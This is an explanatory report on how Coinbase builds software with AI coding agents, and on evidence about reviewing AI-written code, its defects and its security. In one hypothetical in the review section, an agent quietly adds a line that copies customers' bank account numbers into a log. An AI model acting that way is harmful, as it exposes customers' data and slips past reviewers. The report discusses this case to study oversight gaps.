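The first agent gathers background from the company's systems and writes a detailed specification. Another can produce designs from Coinbase's standard components. Several agents then examine the repositories, write the code and open pull requests. The last stage runs the app on cloud simulators of different phones. Agents record videos of the app before and after the change, compare the app's behavior with the specification and post the results in Slack, so that staff can try the new version.

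In one demonstration, four agents tested a change to a button on different iPhone models at the same time, and ZenML says the system can run 50. The person decides what the feature should do and judges whether the finished version does it. ZenML describes Tracer Bullet as covering everything up to production, but Arize says it ends with an internal release. Arize's description fits the stages better, since the last one gives the app to staff rather than customers.

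Turakhia's rule for working this way is "plan, don't prompt." A prompt might be just "Fix the withdrawal box," while a plan describes the result the customer should see, how the app behaves now and which repositories are involved. It also lists known edge cases and risks, the conditions the new version must meet, and the tests or recordings the agent must return as evidence. Arize suggests that spending twenty minutes on these details can prevent hours of steering the agent later.

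Suppose the plan for the Chicago bug specifies only that "1,000" must be read as one thousand. A colleague in Berlin tries the build and finds that "1,5" has become 15. Under Turakhia's rule, the engineer would add the German case to the plan and run the agent again instead of repairing the code by hand.

This is useful even for such a small repair, though it sounds wasteful. If she changes only the code, the plan still describes the wrong behavior, and another agent that works from it may bring the bug back. Once she corrects the plan, other agents can use it too.

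The comparison isn't perfect, because an LLM can produce different code from the same plan. A rerun might fix Berlin and break something that worked before, and the tests would catch this only if they covered it. The rule therefore works best with thorough tests and fast builds. Coinbase has worked on both, and Turakhia says a better build and testing environment contributed to a 73% increase in pull requests merged without human implementation work. That figure is a growth rate, so it doesn't show what share of all pull requests were merged this way.

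The rule grew out of an experiment in January 2026, when Turakhia asked his engineers to delete their code editors and write no code for two weeks, according to Linear, or nearly three, according to Arize. Without editors, the engineers had almost no way to correct the software except by correcting the instructions. But the rule doesn't seem to apply throughout Coinbase. Moreira and Mathew describe engineers spending a few days reviewing and refining code that an agent generated in hours.

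### Which code gets which treatment

Witoff places Coinbase's code on a spectrum from core cryptography, which specialists check line by line, to internal prototypes, which are fully automated. Core systems are in the middle.

Core cryptography includes the code that handles private keys, the secret numbers that authorize transfers of coins. A thief who exploits a flaw in this code may be able to move customers' money. One current example is PQ-CoreKMS. *Cryptographers form CIRG as Coinbase plays down AI encryption rumors* (2026) describes it as a key-management system that Coinbase is building for post-quantum signatures, which are digital signatures designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. By Witoff's account, specialists should be checking every line of its cryptography.

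But they needn't have typed every line. If an agent drafted a cryptographic function and a specialist verified it, the code would belong at the strictest end of the spectrum and still count as written by AI. Witoff's spectrum is mostly about how closely people check the code, which is separate from how much of it they write.

Prototypes need less checking because only staff use them. Coinbase Wallet's teams try out hundreds and do the extra work needed for a public release only on those that prove useful. According to ZenML, the team has explored letting early internal builds skip the usual automated tests. In one trial, two engineers used agents to rebuild about 85% of the Wallet app in a week. The rebuild didn't go into production, where reliability and security matter much more, because of the remaining 15%.

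Core systems are harder to classify because one repository can hold both harmless text and code that moves money. Turakhia's team therefore grades each change by risk. Agents can review the less risky changes, but people thoroughly test and approve any that affect how money moves.

Coinbase's repository sensitivity matrix, which it described in August 2025, applies to whole repositories and sets out what their owners must do before anyone can use LLM-based tools on the code. Cesmat and Venkatramani don't list the criteria, but Cesmat mentioned some to Syntax, including test coverage, how often a team releases code and its scores on internal scorecards. These criteria make sense because a team with good tests is more likely to catch an LLM's mistake, and one that releases often can usually correct it sooner.

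The matrix seems to have become part of Coinbase's tools since then. Rodi and Wolf say the company built Mux in-house partly because connecting an outside product to its "repo sensitivity controls" would have required significant security work. Coinbase also reported in February 2026 that the team behind its invoicing product had used "scoped repository sandboxing", which suggests that the team confined AI tools to selected code.

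In 2025 Coinbase's Cesmat and Venkatramani said AI wasn't helping much with low-level systems, cloud infrastructure or the complex, critical systems behind the exchange. It was doing better with user interfaces, less sensitive data services, tests and brand-new products. Cesmat told Syntax that LLMs were very good at copying patterns, such as adding one more screen to an app that already had many. He said he wouldn't rely on them for new architecture.

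Some of the difficulty came from the choice of tool. Engineers writing in Solidity, a language for programs that run on blockchains, got poor results with Cursor but much better ones with Claude Code. So we shouldn't treat the 2025 list as permanent, especially as the models have improved a lot since.

Infrastructure has probably changed the most. In *Rob Witoff, Coinbase Head of Platform*, Witoff said that keeping up with blockchain upgrades used to be deeply manual and was now heavily automated. AI also helps engineers find the causes of incidents. He was talking about running systems as well as writing code, so this isn't direct evidence about who writes the infrastructure software. But AI clearly does more infrastructure work than it did in 2025.

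There is less evidence about the exchange itself. Moreira and Mathew's agent built pages showing derivatives positions, orders and liquidations, along with the services behind them, but these were for an internal tool, not the program that matches buyers with sellers. Turakhia's most dramatic examples come from Coinbase Wallet, an app whose users hold their own keys. Engineers probably use AI on the critical exchange systems too, since Witoff's range implies that little code is written without it, but they may mostly use it to complete lines and write tests.

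### Hard cases

Suppose a cryptographer writes 300 lines by hand and then asks an LLM to look for flaws. If it finds none, it seems wrong to say that she wrote the code with AI, because the LLM had no effect on it. If it finds a flaw and she rewrites ten lines herself, AI has helped shape the code, and one could reasonably say that she wrote it with AI. A count of AI-written lines would be zero in both cases.

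AI can be useful for finding flaws in a design. According to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Says AI Has Not Yet Defeated Encryption* (2026), Coinbase pointed to AI-assisted research that found weaknesses in a proposed post-quantum signature design before anyone deployed it. Anyone who redesigns the scheme will be building on findings that AI helped produce, even if they write every line of the new version themselves.

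The developers of SQLite, a widely used database program, are stricter about authorship. Willison quotes their policy, which rules out code written by agents. The developers will look at a well-written outside pull request as a proof of concept, but then write the change again themselves, so they type all the code even when some of the ideas came from outsiders.

The reverse happens when a person supplies the ideas and an agent does all the typing. Suppose an agent writes 200 lines and a reviewer explains why 120 of them are wrong. AI's share of the text is 100% if the agent rewrites those lines and 40% if the reviewer does, even though she found the same mistakes and the final code could be identical. Under Witoff's wording, all 200 lines count either way, because they were written "by or with" an LLM.

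A product manager's request raises a different problem because the code may have no engineer among its authors. Cesmat told Syntax that product managers sometimes wrote detailed tickets, perhaps with AI's help, which an agent could pick up and turn into code for review. The agent decided how to build the feature the product manager had described. An engineer was still responsible for maintaining the agent, so Coinbase can hold someone to account, but that doesn't make the engineer the code's author. Some product managers also wrote code themselves, as Coinbase had always allowed.

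By November 2026, even the request for a feature might not come directly from a person. Benzinga's *Coinbase CEO Says AI Agents Are Sending Hundreds of Feature Requests Daily* (2026) reported Armstrong's claim that some of the resulting updates went live in under 24 hours. According to EconoTimes' *Coinbase CEO Brian Armstrong Uses Personal Dashboard to Review AI Agent Work* (2026), he looks through agents' work on a personal dashboard and says every change still gets human review and security checks. If an agent both requests a feature and writes it, that review may be the only work a person does on it.

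## How AI-written code is reviewed

People at Coinbase use "review" to mean at least four kinds of check: reading every line of a pull request, trying the finished product, approving a summary of what could go wrong, or having another AI do the checking.

These checks find different mistakes. Suppose the agent that fixes the Chicago customer's withdrawal box also adds a line that copies bank account numbers into a log file, because that helped it find the bug. Someone who reads every line will probably notice, but someone who tries the new build can't, because nothing on the screen changes. Someone who approves a risk summary will find out only if the summary mentions the log. An AI reviewer may well flag the line, but unless it can block the merge, a person still has to act on the warning.

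In the first three cases, Coinbase could truthfully say that a person had reviewed the change.

### Cesmat's two rules

In October 2025 Cesmat told Syntax about two rules for using AI on Coinbase's code. The first is that AI's work is always attributed, which keeps a developer responsible for it. The second is that AI never makes the final decision, so whatever an LLM writes is only a suggestion until the right people approve it. Cesmat said all code went through the same developer review and testing, however the engineer had produced it.

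He also expected review to slow everything down. A developer could now produce three pull requests a day, but reviewing three was "still just as painful as ever". He hoped to automate 30% to 40% of the process, starting with the first round of comments and the handling of automated checks that fail for trivial reasons. Coinbase was already trying Greptile, an AI reviewer that learns from comments people left on earlier pull requests. Automating part of the review was compatible with the second rule as long as a person still made the final decision.

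### A pull request with 85 files

In the first runs of the Figma-to-code pilot, the agent put all its code for the pages that users see into one pull request, with 85 files and over 6,300 added lines. Its pull request for the services behind those pages had 19 files and over 14,000 lines. Moreira and Mathew write that the code was correct and that both pull requests merged, but that "no reviewer can do a careful pass on a PR that size."

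At ten seconds per line, reviewing the first pull request would take 17.5 hours and the second almost 39. Both merged, so whoever approved them presumably relied on the automated checks and on how the pages behaved.

The team then had the agent deliver its work in pieces, using the approved plan, the scaffold of empty placeholders and the separate workers described earlier. Each worker must pass the same checks on formatting, data types and tests before it opens its pull request. When the team regenerated the same pages, it got seven pull requests in a single afternoon instead of one 85-file pull request.

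If the total length stayed about the same, each contained roughly 900 lines, which would take two and a half hours to read at ten seconds a line. The total is still 17.5 hours, but several people can share the reading, and each person has to keep only one component in mind. Moreira and Mathew report that review became faster, but they don't give a figure. However, a reviewer who sees only one component may miss a conflict with another.

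Smaller pull requests still needed the human corrections mentioned earlier, from business rules to missing tests. Automated checks are poor at finding these faults because neither a misplaced column nor a missing test causes a test to fail.

The team's rules document also leaves reviewers fewer mistakes to find, because its rules on validation, permissions and error handling help the agent avoid common ones. Writing a rule once can save reviewers from catching the same mistake repeatedly.

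### Sail and the agent reviewers

Coinbase Wallet also saves reviewers' time with the risk grades mentioned earlier. Sail, the system that assigns them, also checks each change for security problems. According to Arize, people then focus on the riskiest spots and the changes with the largest effects, including anything that moves money, while lower-risk changes can go through "agent review councils". Turakhia said security reviews that used to take three days can now take five minutes.

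Arize doesn't explain how a council reaches its verdict, but the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare has described a similar system. Up to seven AI reviewers examine a change, each with a specialty such as security, performance or documentation. A coordinating agent removes duplicate findings, judges how serious the rest are and posts a single comment. It approves clean code and can block a merge. Cloudflare has run the system on tens of thousands of pull requests.

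Anthropic uses AI risk ratings at an earlier stage, when its staff review the security of a planned project. Once the company was confident that Claude rated risk accurately, it let teams approve their own projects if Claude rated the launch's risk low enough.

If Sail rates a dangerous change as harmless, the change may never get a careful human check. The rule about money helps, but it isn't always obvious which code moves money. Suppose the comma fix belongs in a small function that reads numbers from any text box. The withdrawal box relies on this function, but nothing in the function mentions an account or a coin, so Sail would have to trace every place that uses it. An agent may do this better than a hurried engineer, but the public accounts of Sail don't include an error rate.

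### What Coinbase has said about review

| When | Who | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Cesmat | AI never makes the final decision |
| Mid-2026 | Turakhia | Line-by-line human review "will trend to zero" |
| 2026 | Turakhia, on Coinbase Wallet | Agents can review lower-risk changes; people approve anything that moves money |
| 7 November 2026 | Armstrong | Every change still gets human review and security checks |
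| 20 November 2026 | Armstrong | Many of the pull requests in his own AI workflow need major changes |
| Late November 2026 | Coinbase | AI agents review every line before deployment |

Most of these statements are compatible because they refer to different kinds of review. AI can read every line while people judge the result. According to Cursor, Turakhia expects this division of labor, with engineers evaluating the finished products that agents deliver. Armstrong already works this way to some extent. EconoTimes reported that he can examine screenshots and demo videos when his agents propose a product change. So "human review" in his statement doesn't necessarily mean that anyone reads the code. EconoTimes later reported that AI agents review every line, but didn't specify whether people also read any of those lines.

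The low-risk changes are harder to reconcile with Cesmat's rule. If a council of agents can approve one by itself, some changes get no human review and AI makes the final decision. A person may still have to merge the change after the council approves it, which would fit with CEEcil, the Coinbase agent that can't merge its own work. Armstrong may also have meant only the changes that pass through his own dashboard, which was the subject of his post. The public statements don't make clear whether either explanation is right.

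Armstrong's post of 20 November is a useful contrast to the others. He describes a setup with agents for coding, testing and following up on reviews, and says many of the pull requests still needed major changes. This is some evidence that human review there is more than a formality, but he gives no rate, and the post doesn't show how many faults went unnoticed.

### "It's safe because people review it"

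An exchange that uses a lot of AI-written code can defend it by pointing to human review. Spelled out, the argument needs several premises:

1. A person reviews each change before it reaches customers.
2. Reviewers have enough time.
3. They understand the change.
4. They catch the mistakes that matter.
5. They are free to refuse.

Coinbase hasn't published the data needed to test these premises on its own code. Most of the research uses public GitHub projects, where volunteers do much of the work and mistakes rarely cost people their savings. The percentages in these studies may therefore not apply to Coinbase, but its reviewers face many of the same pressures.

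Many pull requests created by AI agents on GitHub show no sign of human review. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 of them from AIDev, a public dataset of agents' work. They found no recorded review for 61.4% and visible human participation in only 15.9%. But in projects with pull requests from both agents and people, human participation was almost the same, at 30.1% for agents' work and 30.8% for people's. The low overall figure therefore seems to be due more to which projects use agents than to reviewers ignoring AI-written code. The records also miss anyone who read a change without commenting.

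In those reviews, about 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% of their comments on other people's pull requests. These instructions can be a sensible response to a fault, but they can also keep the work moving without anyone evaluating it.

Human review of agents' work has probably become more common since then. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that over half of merged agent pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for human-written pull requests. But Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026), which used a smaller sample, found that 44.3% of 230 agent pull requests merged in May and early June 2026 had no human reviewer.

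Part of this gap may come from how a reviewer is defined. Amplifying excludes the author of the pull request, and a coding agent often works under its user's account, so the user counts as the author. Agarwal and colleagues faced the same problem. For 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had started the agent, compared with 21.5% for human-written ones. If this developer counts as a reviewer, agents' work gets more independent review than people's, and if not, it gets less. The same question applies to a Coinbase engineer who checks the work of five agents in Mux, because the engineer didn't write the code but chose the task and probably wants it finished.

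### Whether reviewers have time

By mid-2026, the average Coinbase engineer was merging 55% more pull requests than at the start of the year, according to Cursor. If engineers review one another's work, each also has 55% more to review, unless AI takes over some of the reviewing. The review load can also come in bursts. Turakhia runs "speedruns", half-hour sessions in which every developer on the team has to ship a pull request, and the early sessions produced 50 to 70 pull requests.

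AI-written code doesn't seem to need less discussion than human-written code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects and found that people exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments over AI-generated code. Findings on the number of comments are mixed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than people's did, while Agarwal and colleagues found less discussion of agents' work. Comment counts also don't reliably measure human effort, since Duma and colleagues found that AI agents wrote about 72% of the review comments on agents' pull requests.

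AI can save time after a review by making the changes the reviewer asks for. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research in which Google's developers used machine-generated edits to address 7.5% of reviewers' comments. Current agents can probably handle a much larger share.

Reviewers short of time may look less closely. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. As reviewers gained experience, their comments on specific lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The typical wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which suggests that pull requests spent longer in a queue. Approval of pull requests written by people in the same projects fell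 over the same months, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general.

Yu and colleagues think habit explains the rise in approvals better than justified trust does, mainly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut back most on comments. That isn't very strong evidence, since better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. Stronger evidence is that approval rose with a reviewer's own experience and hardly at all with the calendar date. If improving agents were the whole explanation, the date should have mattered more. But experienced users may also have learned which tasks to give an agent, and Yu and colleagues didn't measure the code's quality directly.

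*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports the same pattern after accounting for the date and size of each pull request. But it also draws on AIDev, so it doesn't independently confirm the pattern.

There is no sign that knowing AI wrote the code makes reviewers careless. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) reports an experiment that tracked the eye movements of 32 participants as they reviewed code, some of it labeled as LLM-generated. They scrutinized the labeled code as closely as the rest and spent longer on it. This is mildly encouraging for Coinbase's attribution rule, but a short experiment can't show how someone reviews agent pull requests on a busy workday after already reviewing many, which is closer to what Yu and colleagues measured.

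### Whether they understand the change

Agarwal and colleagues also gathered 38,709 blog posts and Reddit threads in which programmers write about review. They used an LLM to label passages from a sample of 3,100 and worked out by hand how the claims in those passages relate to each other. From this they developed a theory of what programmers believe is happening, but they haven't tested it yet.

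Two of the claims concern understanding. The first is that AI-written code looks polished, so reviewers question it less than they would clumsy code and can miss subtle errors. The second is that nobody may know why the code is the way it is. A reviewer can ask a colleague why she chose an approach, but often has to infer the purpose of an agent's code from the code itself, which makes it hard to judge whether the code is correct.

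Coinbase partly addresses the second problem. Turakhia's "plan, don't prompt" rule requires the purpose to be written down before the agent starts, so a reviewer can compare the code with it. The derivatives pages also offer an encouraging example. When the lead engineer had to step away partway through, a colleague with no background in the project took over the generated code without losing time. However, Moreira and Mathew were describing a success of their own system, and the code closely followed an existing pattern.

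Many programmers in Agarwal and colleagues' sample thought that people learn to review by writing code and reading other people's code carefully. A team that stops doing both could gradually lose the understanding and skill it needs to supervise its agents. Handing reviews to AI could speed up this loss, because human reviewers also teach. Zhong and colleagues found that over 95% of AI reviewers' comments were about improving the code or finding defects, whereas people also asked what a change was for and shared what they knew.

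### Whether they catch what matters

Coinbase relies on AI to read every line, so the kinds of mistakes AI reviewers miss matter. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small tests in which AI reviewed Python functions, each with one planted bug. Claude found all five textbook bugs in every run, including a leap-year mistake and an off-by-one count.

The next set of functions broke conventions from particular fields. One taxed all income at a single rate instead of using brackets, and another divided an annual insurance premium by 365 even in leap years. Detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and how obscure the convention was. The test included only a few functions, and newer models may do better, but these errors are hard to spot because code can be internally consistent and still break a real-world convention. The German decimal comma is a mistake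 of this kind, and finance has many others. A reviewer who knows the convention can catch the error, and so can an AI if someone has put the convention in the plan.

The value of AI review also depends on whether developers act on its findings. In the projects that Zhong and colleagues studied, developers adopted 56.5% of code suggestions from people but only 16.6% of those from AI. The adopted AI suggestions also increased the code's length and complexity more than the adopted human ones did. Developers may have ignored some good advice because it came from a machine, and the data end in November 2025, so current AI reviewers are probably more useful than these figures suggest.

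Another problem is that an AI reviewer may not be independent of the agent that wrote the code. Zhong and colleagues found 928 conversations in which an AI agent reviewed AI-written code, and in 94% of them the agent was reviewing its own work. Coinbase calls its reviewers "dedicated" agents, which suggests they are separate from the ones that write the code. But if both run on the same model, they may miss the same errors.

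Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, compared pull requests that people commented on with those that only automated reviewers commented on. Among those without a formal verdict, 68.4% of the 1,176 with human reviewers were merged, compared with 45.2% of the 281 with only automated ones. Maintainers may just not have commented on pull requests they didn't want, so the difference doesn't show that automated review made the others fail.

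The same researchers looked at 98 pull requests that had only automated reviews and were closed without being merged. In 60% of them, fewer than a third of the comments raised an important issue. That leaves developers a lot of noise to sort through, but the researchers didn't check whether merged pull requests had less. Many of the tools were security scanners rather than general reviewers. The results are a reason to doubt that every automated reviewer is good enough, but they are weak evidence about a system like Cloudflare's, which filters its findings before anyone sees them.

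### Whether they are free to refuse

Reviewers of open-source projects sometimes reject agents' work. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) cites a study of 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code across 157 projects. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, and 54.9% of those merged needed no further changes, so about 46% of the 567 were accepted as submitted. Merge rates vary widely by agent. Amplifying found that 91.5% of Claude Code's pull requests were merged, compared with 43.3% of those from Jules, Google's coding agent.

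An open-source maintainer usually has no obligation to the contributor, whereas a reviewer at Coinbase works with the person who wants the change, and both have reason to avoid delays. Turakhia's long-term target is to get from an idea to a feature in production in four hours, and sending back a pull request can use up most of that time. Engineers can still reject code they distrust, and the rule about money gives them firm grounds to do so where it matters most. For everything else, a good test would be how often Coinbase's reviewers reject an agent's pull request or send it back at each of Sail's risk levels, but Coinbase doesn't appear to have published those figures.

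## Bugs, security and the May 2026 outage

Some mistakes get past every reviewer, human or AI. The damage they do depends on three numbers:

expected harm = changes merged × defects per change × average harm per defect

A defect here means a coding mistake that reaches customers. People arguing about whether AI-written code is worse than human code usually mean defects per change, but the risk to Coinbase's customers is the product of all three numbers.

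### More defects at a lower rate

Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes a month and 2% of them, or 20, contain a defect. With AI, it merges 1,550 changes and the defect rate falls to 1.6%. That is the same 55% increase in merged changes that Cursor reported for the average Coinbase engineer. Each change is a fifth less likely to be faulty, but about 25 defects a month reach customers instead of 20. To keep the total at 20, the defect rate would have to fall to 1.29%.

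*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized business-software company whose chief technology officer told engineers to double their output with AI. By the end of the study in April 2026, the company labeled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. At that level of AI use, each developer opened 1.8 times as many pull requests as before and 1.4 times as many reverts, which undo an earlier change. Reverts therefore fell by about 22% as a share of all pull requests.

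Bug fixes rose even faster, to 2.6 times the earlier number per developer. The fixes may have repaired new AI-written code or older mistakes, and He and colleagues couldn't tell which. Reverts are also a crude measure, because they miss defects that nobody notices or that someone repairs in another way. The figures make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, but bugs can increase while revert rates stay stable.

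The third number, harm per defect, matters more at an exchange than at most companies. A misplaced label and a withdrawal ten times too large each count as one defect. Suppose an exchange has 1,000 defects, of which 999 cost $1,000 each to fix and one lets a thief steal $100 million. That one defect accounts for 99% of the loss, and halving the number of other defects would reduce the loss by only about half a percent. A low average defect rate is therefore only mildly reassuring, because it matters a lot which code has the defects.

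### The "red flag" of September 2025

Armstrong's announcement that AI wrote 40% of Coinbase's daily code drew criticism within days, mostly about that figure. Larry Lyu, founder of the decentralized exchange Dango, called it "a giant red flag for any security-sensitive business," according to CryptoSlate's *Coinbase CEO reveals 40% of the company’s code is AI generated* (2025). Adam Cochran, a partner at the venture firm Cinneamhain Ventures, said it wasn't what he wanted to hear from a company that stores financial assets. He accepted that AI could help programmers but thought it was unproven at scale in financial infrastructure. Coinbase held more than $420 billion for its users at the time.

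Others objected to the target itself. Protos' *Coinbase thinks vibe-coding 50% of its platform is a good idea* reported that an engineer at Offchain Labs, a blockchain software company, called the percentage "ridiculously easy to game" and said a company should try to minimize its code. The pseudonymous security researcher samczsun wrote only that "this explains a lot." Another critic dreaded having to debug the result.

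Some people brought up a data breach that had exposed almost 70,000 Coinbase users and asked whether AI had written the code that protected those users' identity documents. Protos cites no evidence that faulty code caused the breach.

Armstrong's original post had already answered part of the criticism by saying that AI-generated code had to be "reviewed and understood" and that some areas of the business couldn't use it. Richard Wu, co-founder of the crypto company Tensor, defended him. Wu compared bad AI output to a junior engineer's mistakes, which code review, automated tests and style checks are meant to catch. With such practices, he thought AI could generate 90% of high-quality code within five years. Witoff's range passed 90% in ten months, though he counted more loosely and set no quality condition.

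Coinbase had data on its bugs that its critics lacked, and the most damaging statement came from its own staff. In the August 2025 post that Armstrong linked to below his announcement, Cesmat and Venkatramani wrote that they had seen that growing use of AI in development "increases bugs." They gave no figure and didn't specify whether they meant bugs per change or in total. If Coinbase was producing more code, the total could have risen without any drop in code quality.

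They added that "tools don't ship bugs, humans do." This is a reasonable rule about who answers for a mistake, but it doesn't make mistakes less likely. The repository sensitivity matrix, which restricts the use of AI tools, is the more substantial part of their answer. The admission is also over a year old, and the models and Coinbase's tools have changed a great deal since.

### Security tests

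Researchers can test whether a model writes secure code without being asked by giving it programming tasks where the obvious solution is unsafe and the description doesn't mention security. For example, a task might be to write a program that looks up a customer by name. A careless program pastes whatever the customer typed into a database command, which lets an attacker type a command of their own.

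Models do much worse on tests of code security than their general ability would suggest. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* gives an average pass rate of 56% across more than 100 models, and the average hasn't improved over time. Veracode tested 11 new models on 80 tasks. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 68%, and six others scored between 50% and 53%. Veracode sells tools for finding security flaws, so it has a commercial interest in poor results.

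An average over 100 models is also weak evidence about Coinbase, which can choose the best ones. Models that reason before writing code seem to write safer code. In earlier Veracode tests, the reasoning versions of GPT-5 scored 70% or more, while the non-reasoning version scored 52%, according to Digitalisation World's *Why LLMs are plateauing*. But if those scores are comparable with the 2026 ones, GPT-5.5 was no better than GPT-5.

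Researchers with no product to sell have reached a similar conclusion. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) built 450 tasks in seven programming languages from 150 vulnerability scenarios, with separate tests for whether the code works and whether it is secure. Six frontier models usually wrote code that worked, but it was rarely secure. Testing both is important because a program that does nothing has no weaknesses, as *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) points out.

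More recent models still have the problem, though how secure their code is depends heavily on the code around it. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) tested five agents, including ones running Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on C and C++ tasks. All five wrote less secure code when the existing code nearby was insecure than when it was secure. Three of them, running slightly older models, also built the server side of web applications. Compared with starting from scratch, working near insecure code made their work worse, and working near secure code made it better. A general instruction to follow good security practice also helped substantially when there was no existing code.

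These results matter for Coinbase because its Figma-to-code agent works by imitating an existing feature. An agent that copies an old, careless withdrawal form will probably reproduce its flaws. The sensitivity matrix limits the damage an agent can do, and if a team has to clean up its code before using AI, its agents will also have better code to imitate.

The tests deliberately use tasks in which security mistakes are easy to make, so their scores don't mean that half of all AI-written code is dangerous. Flaws are less common in ordinary projects. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites an analysis of 7,703 GitHub files that their authors attributed to AI, in which 12.1% had at least one detectable weakness. Python files had the highest rate. The scores also don't compare AI with people, who make the same mistakes. That comparison requires projects that contain both AI-written and human-written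 code.

### What happened to projects that adopted Cursor

The best-known study of this kind is *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), which comes mainly from Carnegie Mellon University. The researchers used Cursor configuration files in repositories to find 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, and matched them with 1,380 similar projects that hadn't. They then used difference-in-differences, which compares how each group changed over the same months. If warnings rose by 40% in the Cursor projects but by 10% in the others, for example, only the extra increase would count as an effect of Cursor.

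Warnings from an automatic code checker rose by 30%, and the code's complexity, a score for how hard it is for a person to follow, rose by 42%. Both increases lasted, but the gain in speed was temporary. The projects added far more lines of code at first, then returned to normal after about two months.

The Cursor projects had more warnings mostly because they had more code, as in the calculation above, so the 30% figure is not the defect rate of AI-written code. When the researchers adjusted for the size of each codebase, Cursor no longer had a significant effect on warnings. But the Cursor projects' code was still about 9% more complex than code in projects that were growing in the same way, so AI seems to have made the code itself harder to understand.

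Warnings aren't bugs, and some are false alarms. The study also didn't record which models the projects used, and its data end in August 2025, so the models are now well out of date. Many of the projects were small, with a median of three contributors, and wouldn't have had Coinbase's checks. The study's finding about volume is probably the most reliable, since it doesn't depend on how good the models were.

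### Bugs after merging

A more recent study, *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026), gives a less favorable picture of the defect rate. It traced every line that people and coding agents added to 182 open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026. For each line later changed or deleted, it determined whether the purpose was to fix something.

Lines of code written by AI agents lasted about as long as lines written by people, but bug fixes and other corrections changed agents' lines at a 49% higher rate. The plausible range for that figure is 5% to 112%, and results varied widely between projects. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. An automatic scanner also found 14% more possible security weaknesses per line in agents' code, and 51% more of the most serious kind. The larger gap for serious weaknesses suggests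 that agents' mistakes are on average a little more dangerous.

Suppose a company's output of code rises by 55% and agents write all of it, where people wrote all of it before. If we apply the 49%, bugs in new code go up by a factor of about 2.3. Coinbase's increase is likely to be smaller, because the company grades changes by risk and the models have improved. Review seems to help too. In Xia and Miller's data, each additional 10 percentage points of a project's pull requests merged without review was associated with about 6% more rework for agents' code relative to people's. They couldn't show that skipping review caused the extra rework, since careless projects may also write poor instructions.

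The comparison may make AI look better than it is, because some of the lines counted as human probably came from a chatbot or from line completion. It could also make AI look worse if projects look harder for bugs in agents' code, since they would then fix more of them.

Other researchers have reached different conclusions. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), which compares studies of this type, describes one in which developers changed AI-generated files mostly to add features and human-written files mostly to fix bugs. It argues that which side looks better depends on how the comparison is made, such as whether a study tracks lines or whole files. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that, on several measures, quality differed more between agents than between agents and people. But *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026), which examined 1,210 merged bug fixes by five agents,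 found that the differences between agents largely disappeared once it adjusted for how much code each had changed.

AI-written code in ordinary open-source projects probably had somewhat more bugs per line than human-written code up to the spring of 2026. It's unclear whether this still holds for the best current models, because studies that follow code for months always cover older ones. There is stronger evidence that AI leads to more code, and so to more places for bugs.

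### The case that AI favors defenders

AI also finds flaws, including ones that people wrote years ago. Philip Martin (2026), Coinbase's head of security, argues in the Fortune essay *The AI arms race in cybersecurity has started. Most companies aren’t ready* that security depends largely on context. A company knows its own code, logs and history, while an attacker usually has to guess, so if both have equally capable models, the company should find the weaknesses first. As an example of what such models can do, he cites a 27-year-old bug that one found in OpenBSD, an operating system whose code experts have examined very closely.

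According to EconoTimes, Armstrong made the more modest claim in November 2026 that defenders need AI because attackers already use it, and that a company should plan as if malware will reach its employees.

Martin's argument can be right even if AI writes buggier code than people do. Suppose a company has 1,000 undiscovered flaws in its old code and adds 40 a month. If AI raises the additions to 60 but also finds and fixes 100 a month, the company gets safer. But someone still has to fix the flaws AI finds, and do so before an attacker finds them too. OpenAI's Greg Brockman seems to have the work of fixing flaws in mind when he writes in *The Defender's Window* that his company's coding agent checks changes before release, and that the company wants to avoid merely producing more findings for people to verify.

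Martin acknowledges that the advantage disappears when attackers can read the code as easily as its owners can. This is true of decentralized finance, where programs on a public blockchain handle the money, and of the open-source libraries that nearly all companies use. In both cases, whoever has the better model or searches harder is likely to find the bug first. He also expects the head start to be temporary. A model that needs $10 million of hardware today might need only $100,000 worth in a year or two, which would put it within reach of any well-funded criminal group. The security expert Bruce Schneier told Google Cloud that he expected an arms race lasting several years.

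Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, is more optimistic. He argues that AI can now prove mathematically that even a complicated program is secure, if developers change how they build software. CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto* also reports his caveat that someone has to define "secure," and that a definition can run to over a thousand lines and still leave out something important. An AI could prove that the withdrawal box follows its specification, but the customer in Berlin would still lose money if the specification left out German decimal commas.

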